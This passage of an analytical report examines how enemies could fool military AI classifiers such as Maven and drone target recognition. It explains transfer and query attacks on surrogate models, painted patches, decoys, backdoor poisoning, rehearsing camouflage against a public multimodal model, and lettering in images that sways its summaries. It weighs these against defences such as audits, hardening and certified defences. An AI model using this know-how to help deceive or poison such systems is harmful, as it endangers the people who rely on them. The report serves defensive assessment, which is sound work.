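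Maven is now such a system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that its vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and that the American command for the Middle East fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. The Pentagon has not published how often it retrains these models, but several things could slow retraining. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced vision models for Maven. Frank Whitworth, then its director, told ExecutiveGov that the agency has to train new models for each type of equipment or behaviour it wants to find. He also complained, in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’: NGA struggles to meet rising demand for Maven AI*, that Maven had far more models than in 2017 but the same computing power, and was starting to slow down.

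Formal approval also takes time. In 2025 MeriTalk reported that the agency had accredited only two models. The agency has since invited companies to submit their models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). If a retrained model had to repeat the whole process, an update that takes six days to train would take three months to arrive. The agency may well have a shorter process for small changes, since a long delay would defeat the purpose of retraining.

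Ukrainian developers have fewer such steps. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small models for cheap chips that developers can quickly retrain as conditions at the front change, but it doesn't say how many days this takes. Retraining hardly matters for many drones, because their software doesn't recognise trucks at all. The Kyiv Independent explains that the usual program follows whatever the pilot has selected on the screen, even after jamming cuts the video link. A Russian crew has to deceive the pilot of such a drone. The paint might still make the tracker lose the truck in the last seconds, but this is a different weakness from misidentifying the truck.

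The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made speed a general rule in its AI strategy of January 2026. It writes of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and tells its AI office to put suppliers' latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft needed to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its cloud for top-secret work.

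The 30 days are a goal, and it soon became clear that meeting it would be hard. Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's model Claude. After a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply turn on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

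The rule concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its 30-day period starts when a model is publicly released, and a classifier that the NGA has trained to find missile launchers has no public release.

### What an enemy can obtain without stealing

The architecture of a secret classifier is fairly easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who hears of a military image-recognition system can be fairly sure that it uses a convolutional neural network, the standard type for pictures. They used well-known public designs for the detectors in their own trials. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine, too, retrained publicly available models on pictures from the front. An enemy who doesn't know which public model the developers chose can calculate a pattern against the five or six most likely ones.

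Training pictures are harder to match, but not all of them are secret. Ukrainian developers take some of their pictures from social media, where Russians can collect them too. The NGA runs an unclassified store of 1.4 million images for government, industry and universities to train models on. More than 200 people use it, and most of the images come from commercial satellite companies such as Planet, BlackSky and ICEYE. The store is not open to the public, but such companies sell pictures to many customers, and an enemy could buy similar ones, perhaps through a front company.

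The deceiver has one advantage over the observer because he owns the trucks. He can photograph them from any height, in any weather and with any load, while the observer has only what its drones recorded. The deceiver still has to guess which of these views the observer collected. The Department of War counts "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among its greatest strengths, and says that no other military can replicate it. If that is right, this data is the part of an American classifier that a surrogate will reproduce worst.

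The same strategy makes such data harder to keep secret. Every part of the department has to list its data, at all levels of classification, and anyone who refuses a request from the AI office has to justify the refusal within seven days. Program managers have to document the connections between components well enough for another company to replace one of them. These rules help developers retrain quickly, but they also allow more people to copy a training set, and one of those people may sell it, as William Kampiles sold the KH-11 satellite manual to the Soviets.

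CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. Most will never handle a model file, but those who work with the video can see which objects the classifier marks with yellow boxes. A spy among them could tell an enemy which of its decoys got a box. This would be much slower than a query attack but more informative than looking at where strikes landed.

Commercial language models give an enemy more direct access, since anyone with an account can use the public version. If the Pentagon puts a model into service 30 days after its release, the enemy will have had a month to experiment with it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies mentions plans to use xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. But in Maven, according to CSIS, separate vision models detect objects such as trucks, and the language models help analysts search thousands of detections for patterns. An enemy could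 use the public version to study how a language model would interpret a certain set of detections. He would have to guess what instructions and data the military gives the model, and he would first have to make the vision models produce the false detections.

### The case for secrecy, and against relying on it

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its model parameters and training data above all. An enemy without the parameters must train a surrogate, and one who also lacks the training data must collect and label pictures for it. The resulting attack is also weaker. In their experiment, the classifier was more than twice as accurate against an attacker without this information as against one who had stolen it.

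This can add up over several looks. If an observer has ten independent chances to recognise a truck, at 8 per cent each, it will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

At 18 per cent each, the probability is 0.86. Ten separate flights would come closer to this calculation than ten successive video frames.

But in a note, the team calls the benefit it measured minor and tells the Pentagon to weigh it against the drawbacks of secrecy, which include losing help from outsiders. In Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a public call for proposals, the US Navy admits that its underwater recognition software does badly near the coast, where the seabed varies and marine life causes clutter. An enemy who reads this learns where to lay mines. But a small company can't offer to solve a problem it has never heard of, and an enemy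 with similar software would probably have discovered the same weakness.

Cryptographers have long held that security should not rest on secrecy of this kind. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Researchers who test classifier defences have adopted a similar rule, and usually assume that the attacker knows the model and its defences and can query the model without limit.

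Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, think that this has gone too far. They argue that a defence has to be almost perfect to be published, while attacks are published even when they rely on assumptions that no real attacker could meet. One of their examples is an attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has a full copy of the software and knows almost 25,000 record requests, 30 per cent of the week's total. A doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140. Zhang and colleagues, who have similar doubts, failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the results were cherry-picked.

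Eykholt and colleagues want defenders to protect the whole system around a model, and above all to watch for reconnaissance, such as thousands of odd queries. This makes sense for a hospital or a commercial service but helps little against a transfer attack on a drone, because the enemy's preparations leave no trace in the observer's logs.

Their criticism still applies to the assumption that every attacker has stolen a copy of the classifier. An owner who prepares only for theft may reject an easy measure because it would not stop someone with a full copy, even though it would stop most other attackers. Examining pictures at several sizes could be such a measure.

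Kerckhoffs's principle is also hard to apply to a classifier because a classifier has no good equivalent of a cipher's key. A cipher's users can replace its short key every day, and an old key doesn't help the enemy read new messages. Replacing a classifier's parameters gives much less protection. In RAND's experiment, a new set trained on the same pictures made a difference of only two points. Secretly shuffling the pixels works more like a key, but few owners would accept the loss of accuracy.

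The value of guarding the parameter file depends on what else the enemy has. If the architecture is public and the training pictures are for sale, then by RAND's figures guarding the file gains the owner two points, and retraining the classifier every week on the same pictures adds almost nothing. The owner would do better to guard training pictures that nobody else can take.

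## Judging how exposed a particular military system is

Experts disagree about how much the owner of a military classifier should worry about attacks. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) listed the military among the five areas most immediately exposed to attacks on AI. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that calculated attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but "infeasible in most cases".

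### What RAND and Belfer disagree about

Comiter expects enemies to capture drones and weapons routinely, with the models still on board. He also expects the armed forces to share a few expensive sets of training pictures among many programmes, so stealing one set would expose every model trained on it. Outside contractors may label the pictures. An enemy who has prepared an attack may save it for a critical moment, which would leave the owner with no earlier failures to learn from.

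Most of these are reasons to think that an enemy will get hold of the model or its training pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave the hiding side every model parameter in their Jeep trial, and the patches still did nothing above about 100 feet. Comiter and RAND can therefore both be right, Comiter about theft and RAND about patches, because a stolen model helps to hide a vehicle only if the camera also captures the pattern.

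Comiter argues that attacks on classifiers are practical by comparing them to deepfakes. Amateurs could make these fake videos because somebody had packaged a difficult method in a simple app that ordinary computers could run. He thinks that turning existing attack software into a similar app would be "a weekend project". He is probably right that an app could calculate the pattern, but someone would still have to print or paint it and get it in front of a camera, which a deepfake doesn't require. His opening example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, involves a car's camera at close range.

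The two reports also count different attacks. RAND's team studied only physical attempts to hide objects. They left out decoys because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred it. They excluded digital attacks because these require a cyberattack, and an intruder could then do more destructive things. Comiter counts digital attacks and also poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes useful to the enemy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which advises the US Air Force, likewise places the most likely risks in cyber access to the data, the model or its output.

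RAND's headline finding is more sweeping than its judgements of particular systems. Zhang and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that other researchers developed and that requires only the ability to query the system. It worked in 34 to 68 per cent of attempts against systems other than the one it was calculated on, and in 70 to 100 per cent when played through the air. The RAND team thought such attacks could be approaching operational relevance, although the experimenters usually put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. The team thought attacks on radar classifiers were less relevant, because someone who can transmit false echoes can also hide an object from human analysts and has no reason to settle for a disturbance that fools only software.

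In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies not to pay for hardened models, but see a special risk for governments, whose enemies are states with the resources to try many routes at once. They rate evasion with full knowledge of a model as impractical, because an enemy with that much access has easier ways to do harm. They rate evasion with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic. Both ratings are based on their judgement rather than on measurements.

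### The decoys that RAND left out

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a deception in Ukraine that required only one radio call. One night in January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, nobody knew which side held a certain trench. Maurin knew that the Russians were listening, so he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to search the trench, which revealed who held it.

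Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in its air attacks. Its Gerbera and Parodiya drones are made of foam or wood and carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that bends radar waves so that they return strongly to the radar. The lens makes the drones look like an armed Shahed on the radar screen. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys made up half of some swarms and cost less than $10,000 each.

Whether such a decoy pays depends on what it makes the observer do. If it costs *c*, draws a response with probability *q*, and the response costs *R*, it wastes more than it costs when

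*qR* > *c*.

If every decoy draws one interceptor, a $10,000 decoy is an excellent bargain against a $500,000 missile. Against the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone priced at $2,500, the same decoy loses its owner $7,500, unless it also helps an armed drone get through.

None of this shows that decoys fool classifiers. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says he is proposing that they affect automated classification and has not observed it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake.

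### An order of questions

Zhang and colleagues recommend asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with a system, what he can plausibly do, what it would cost him, and what the owner could do in return. Comiter's test is broader, since it also asks whether the owner needs AI for the job at all. Neither list has a separate place for the sensor, where RAND's own patches failed. An assessor can combine them in this order:

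1. What does the enemy gain from an error? One truck that gets through is worth less than a missile site that stays hidden for a month.
2. What access does he have? He may hold a copy of the model, an account with a public version, or only pictures of his own equipment.
3. Does the pattern survive the sensor? It has to cover enough pixels, from the right angles, for as long as the observer is looking.
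4. Who checks the output? A person who sees only what the software flags won't notice what it misses.
5. What would a cheaper deception achieve? If netting works as well, the enemy has little reason to calculate anything.

A discouraging answer for the deceiver to any of the first three questions can rule out a calculated attack. The fifth question still needs an answer, because the owner loses just as much when camouflage netting defeats the system.

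### A detection every 3.3 seconds?

For video, the answer to the third question depends heavily on how errors are spread over time. RAND calculates that a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames, at 30 frames a second, would allow one detection every 3.3 seconds, but this holds only if errors in successive frames are independent.

That is reasonable for errors caused by camera noise, which changes with every frame. Errors caused by the vehicle's angle, its distance or the light will last longer. Suppose that a result, right or wrong, persists for a time τ before chance decides again, and that each new result is a detection with probability *q*, here 0.01. The average wait becomes

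τ/*q*.

If τ is one second, the wait is 1/0.01 = 100 seconds instead of 3.3. For a truck that stays in view for 20 seconds, the chance of at least one detection falls from 99.8 per cent to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A system's exposure also depends on what its software does with a detection. Software that reacts to every detection also reacts to every momentary false alarm, so a designer might require three detections within a second before the software starts a track. If errors are independent, false alarms take almost two minutes on average to start a track, because three rare errors must occur within the same second. If errors persist for a second, each one produces detections in 30 frames and starts a track at once, but the average wait for such an error is 100 seconds. For this tracker, an estimate of 3.3 seconds is far too short under either assumption.

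RAND's argument is stronger if the patch works less often. At 80 per cent success and one-second persistence, the average wait is only five seconds, and the outdoor tests described earlier give no reason to expect a patch on a moving vehicle to succeed even 80 per cent of the time. An owner can measure τ by running the detector on old footage and timing how long its mistakes last.

### Three invented systems

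The following examples apply the five questions to hypothetical systems. The table lists the assumptions, and changing them could change the conclusions.

| | Satellite search | Attack drone | Summaries for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A classifier looks for missile sites in 10,000 pictures a day | A model on board finds trucks along a road | A commercial model describes new pictures in a short text |
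| What the enemy wants to hide | One site, 50 metres across, for 30 days | A truck, for one trip | Vehicles gathering at a depot, for a few days |
| The enemy's access | Pictures of his own sites; public models | A readable copy from a captured drone | An account with the public version |
| Camera | 30-centimetre pixels, one picture a day | 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view | 30-centimetre pixels, one picture a day |
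| Who checks | Analysts see every alert and a random 1 per cent of the rest | Nobody, once the drone is on its way | An analyst reads the text and opens the pictures it mentions |

### The satellite classifier

A missile site that stays hidden for a month is very valuable to the enemy. He cannot copy or query the classifier, so he has to calculate the pattern on a surrogate model. He will have good pictures to train it because the sites are his own. Comiter makes the same point about a system that recognises enemy aircraft by their radar signatures.

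Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time in realistic settings, compared with 100 per cent for attackers with full knowledge. We can assume a one-third chance that the pattern works on a given day.

A pattern 50 metres wide covers about 167 pixels in each direction, nearly 28,000 in all, so blur would not defeat it as it did the Jeep's patches. But the pattern has to work in 30 pictures. If the results were independent from day to day, the chance of that would be (1/3)³⁰, practically zero. If the same paint under the same midday light gave the same result every day, the chance would be one third. Shadows, dust and snow vary, so the real chance is somewhere in between. The classifier's owner can estimate it more closely by checking how consistently the classifier recognises known sites from day to day.

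No analyst would overlook a painted square of that size, but an analyst has to open the picture first. With a random check of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 30 pictures comes up is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the observer could spot it within days. In this case, the enemy has about a three-in-four chance of getting through the month without a random check.

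Raff and colleagues recommend such random audits because they give an upper limit on how many attacks the owner could be missing. If *n* audited pictures contain no attack, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of attacks is below about 3/*n*. After 30 days of checking 100 pictures a day and finding no attack, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 pictures a day, that still allows for up to ten attacks a day. To protect a few important places, analysts would do better to open every picture of them, regardless of the classifier's output.

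The owner might also harden the model by adversarial training, which means adding attacked pictures, correctly labelled, to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Raff and colleagues compare the two losses. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* the share of pictures that contain an attack. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that a hardened model handles attacked pictures as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays as long as it lowers accuracy by less than

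*z* = *pA*.

With a 95 per cent accurate model and attacks in 1 per cent of pictures, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. In the satellite example only one picture in 10,000 contains an attack, so the owner could give up less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But errors do not cost the same. If overlooking the missile site costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

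*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

For *r* = 1,000 it rises to 8.6 percentage points. The decision therefore depends on how bad it would be to miss this one site, which the owner has to judge without using the formula.

The enemy has a simpler option, which is to put a roof over the site. A roof hides the missiles from people as well as from the classifier, needs no surrogate model and works every day. Decoy sites may be worth building if they draw missiles, but they are a poor way to waste analysts' time. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to expose a $10,000 decoy, the enemy has spent $10,000 to waste $10 of the analyst's time. The analyst can also mark the location so that nobody has to examine it again.

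Poisoning might suit this enemy better than paint. Comiter points out that an adversary controls the objects on which the observer collects data. The enemy could mark the roofs of harmless buildings for years, hoping the classifier would learn to treat the mark as a sign of harmlessness, and then put the same mark on a missile site. The National Academies consider this kind of attack, called a backdoor, particularly insidious because the labels in the training data can all be correct, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. But Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic for most organisations, partly because careful studies often find it ineffective. An enemy who cannot see the training set would also not know whether it included his marked roofs.

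### The attack drone

Whoever takes apart a captured drone may get its model without getting into the owner's network, so he can't shut down the system or alter its records. The argument that someone with a full copy of a model has easier ways to do harm therefore does not hold for the drone. Raff and colleagues make an exception for this kind of product. One of their cases is Cylance, an antivirus program. Researchers took it apart to find which pieces of text it treated as signs of a harmless file, and when they added these to malicious files, the program let the files through. Raff and colleagues see hardening the model as one of the few real remedies for such products, because any customer can take one home and study it.

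The drone may recognise a truck before the truck's pattern can have any effect, because its camera resolves the pattern well only at close range. At a distance *d*, the camera covers a width of 2*d* tan 30°. From 500 metres that is 577 metres spread over 1,920 pixels, or 30 centimetres per pixel, the same as in the satellite example. A two-metre pattern is then less than seven pixels wide, while an eight-metre truck covers about 27 pixels, which may well be enough for a detector. From 100 metres the pattern is 33 pixels wide.

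At 30 metres per second, the drone needs about 13 seconds to close from 500 metres to 100. Suppose, generously, that the pattern works at every distance and that errors persist for one second. If it fools the model 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the drone detects the truck during those seconds is 12 per cent. If it fools the model 80 per cent of the time, the chance is

1 − 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.95.

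A success rate that would look impressive in a paper thus protects only about one truck in twenty.

Requiring high confidence before an attack can make a system easier to deceive. Testers distinguish precision, the share of detections that are correct, from recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. The National Academies note that choosing a target may call for high precision and surveillance for high recall. A drone that must not hit school buses should therefore attack only when its model is very confident. In the simple classifier from earlier sections, a truck with a score of 3 gets a confidence of 95 per cent. To prevent an attack, a pattern must lower that score by about 3 if the drone attacks at 50 per cent confidence or more, but by only about 0.8 if it requires at least 90 per cent.

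Hardening makes more sense here than for the satellites. If a third of all trucks carried the pattern and a missed truck were no worse than any other error, the formula would allow a loss of almost 32 percentage points. However, the National Academies warn that defences designed against known attacks do not work against new ones, and the enemy can test his next pattern on the next drone he captures.

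An owner can also avoid giving every drone the same model. Comiter worries about "monocultures", in which one successful attack works on every system that shares a model. Say an owner divides the drones equally among three different models, and a pattern fools one of them 80 per cent of the time and the other two 20 per cent. Across the fleet it works 40 per cent of the time:

(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4.

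The drawback is that the owner has to train, test and update three models. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models. Presumably the owner would hold these back until a war, so that an enemy could not recover them from systems lost earlier. With an expendable drone, that advantage might last only until the first one came down intact.

A truck crew can hang up netting, drive at night or put a cheap dummy by the road whether or not it has a copy of the model. A captured copy also improves these methods, because the crew's engineers can spend an afternoon photographing a truck under six kinds of netting and testing which kind keeps the model from detecting it, without computing any gradients.

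### The commercial model that writes summaries

A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text and can answer questions about them. A military might run the same version of such a model that a company sells to the public, adding its own instructions but no further training. The enemy could not reach the military copy, but with an account could query the public one as often as the company allows.

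He could use the account for a query attack, but the answers come as text, which usually reveals less than scores do, and the company might notice thousands of near-identical pictures. A calculated pattern would also have to work when photographed by the satellite. It would be easier to buy satellite pictures of his own depot, taken on days when he tried different nets, parking patterns or tents, and ask the public model to describe each one. If it mentions vehicles in 19 of the 20 pictures, he uses the arrangement in the twentieth. Camouflage officers used to rehearse on their own photo interpreters and had to hope that the enemy's were similar, but he can rehearse on nearly the same model his enemy uses.

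The rehearsal is imperfect because the military may instruct the model to count vehicles or compare the new picture with last week's, and the model may word its answer differently each time. One success may also be luck, so the deceiver should repeat the question and vary the date.

Multimodal models can also read writing in a picture, which gives an enemy another way to influence the summary. Letters need to be about seven pixels high to be legible, so at 30 centimetres per pixel they must be at least two metres tall. A sign that size is easy to paint on a roof, but an analyst who opened the picture could read it too.

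The most important assumption here is that the analyst opens only the pictures the text mentions. When a detector misses a truck, the picture still appears on the screen and the analyst may notice the unmarked truck, but a summary that reads "no change at the depot" gives the analyst a reason not to look. The National Academies found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood, so there is little evidence on how often an analyst would catch such an omission.

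A second program that only counts vehicles would help. If the summary omits the gathering half the time and the counter misses it 30 per cent of the time, both miss it 15 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. But netting that hides the vehicles from one program will often hide them from the other, so the real figure would be higher.

Comiter offers a useful test for systems that sift more material than people could read, which is whether a successful attack would leave the user worse off than having no system. At worst, an attack on a social network's filter for extremist posts makes the filter useless, which leaves the network no worse off than without one. The same is true of the summaries if they cover pictures that nobody would have opened. But once the military reassigns the analyst who used to look at the depot every morning, an attack can leave it worse off than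 it was before it had the summaries.

### How defence bodies test for this

Since January 2023, US policy on autonomous weapons has required the Pentagon's operational test office to evaluate the systems under its oversight in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The National Academies advise the Air Force to have red teams, groups that play the enemy, rehearse two situations. In the first, the enemy has not broken into any network and relies on camouflage and concealment. In the second, the enemy tries to break in and then uses various attacks on the model. RAND studied the first situation, and Comiter worried mostly about the second.

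The National Academies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, given the protections around them. But such attacks may still succeed if they are developed on a more accessible model and then transferred to the target. The protections were also incomplete. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity continually, only to its enterprise systems. The National Academies recommended extending it to all the Air Force's AI.

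Researchers mostly test attacks on standard collections of pictures, which the National Academies call inadequate for simulating operational attacks. Greater resistance to attacks often seems to come with worse performance, and nobody understands that trade-off well even on these collections.

HEART, the software library for testers, makes at least the digital part of such testing easy. Its guide to black-box attacks takes under 20 minutes to run and requires only basic programming. Testers can replace the sample pictures of things like oil tankers and construction sites with their own. The sample attacks, on ten pictures, demonstrate the software but don't measure how exposed a fielded system is. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester who wanted to show that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Any attack that depends on paint would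 also need a separate outdoor trial.

Some researchers try to replace trials with proof. The National Academies point to progress on certified defences, which guarantee that no patch up to a certain size can change a classifier's answer. One method cuts a picture into overlapping vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and takes a vote. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every pixel and wrapping around at the edge. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

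32 + 19 − 1 = 50

of the 224 strips. In the worst case it takes 50 votes from the right answer and gives them all to one wrong answer. If the right answer leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can overturn it, even if the attacker has stolen the model.

This is attractive for a drone that the enemy will capture, but the guarantee doesn't cover patterns wider than the limit, such as stripes over a whole truck seen from close up. The classifier also has to process 224 strips instead of one picture, and it is less accurate on ordinary images, although the National Academies say newer network designs have reduced both problems.

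DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against deception and tools to evaluate them through its GARD programme. Its SABER programme aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would.

Such teams are unlikely to publish success rates for fielded systems. The National Academies want research on attacking AI kept at appropriate levels of classification, because an adversary's systems may have the same weaknesses. RAND's team tested speech programs on public voice recordings and left out other kinds of intercepted signals, partly so their report could remain unclassified.
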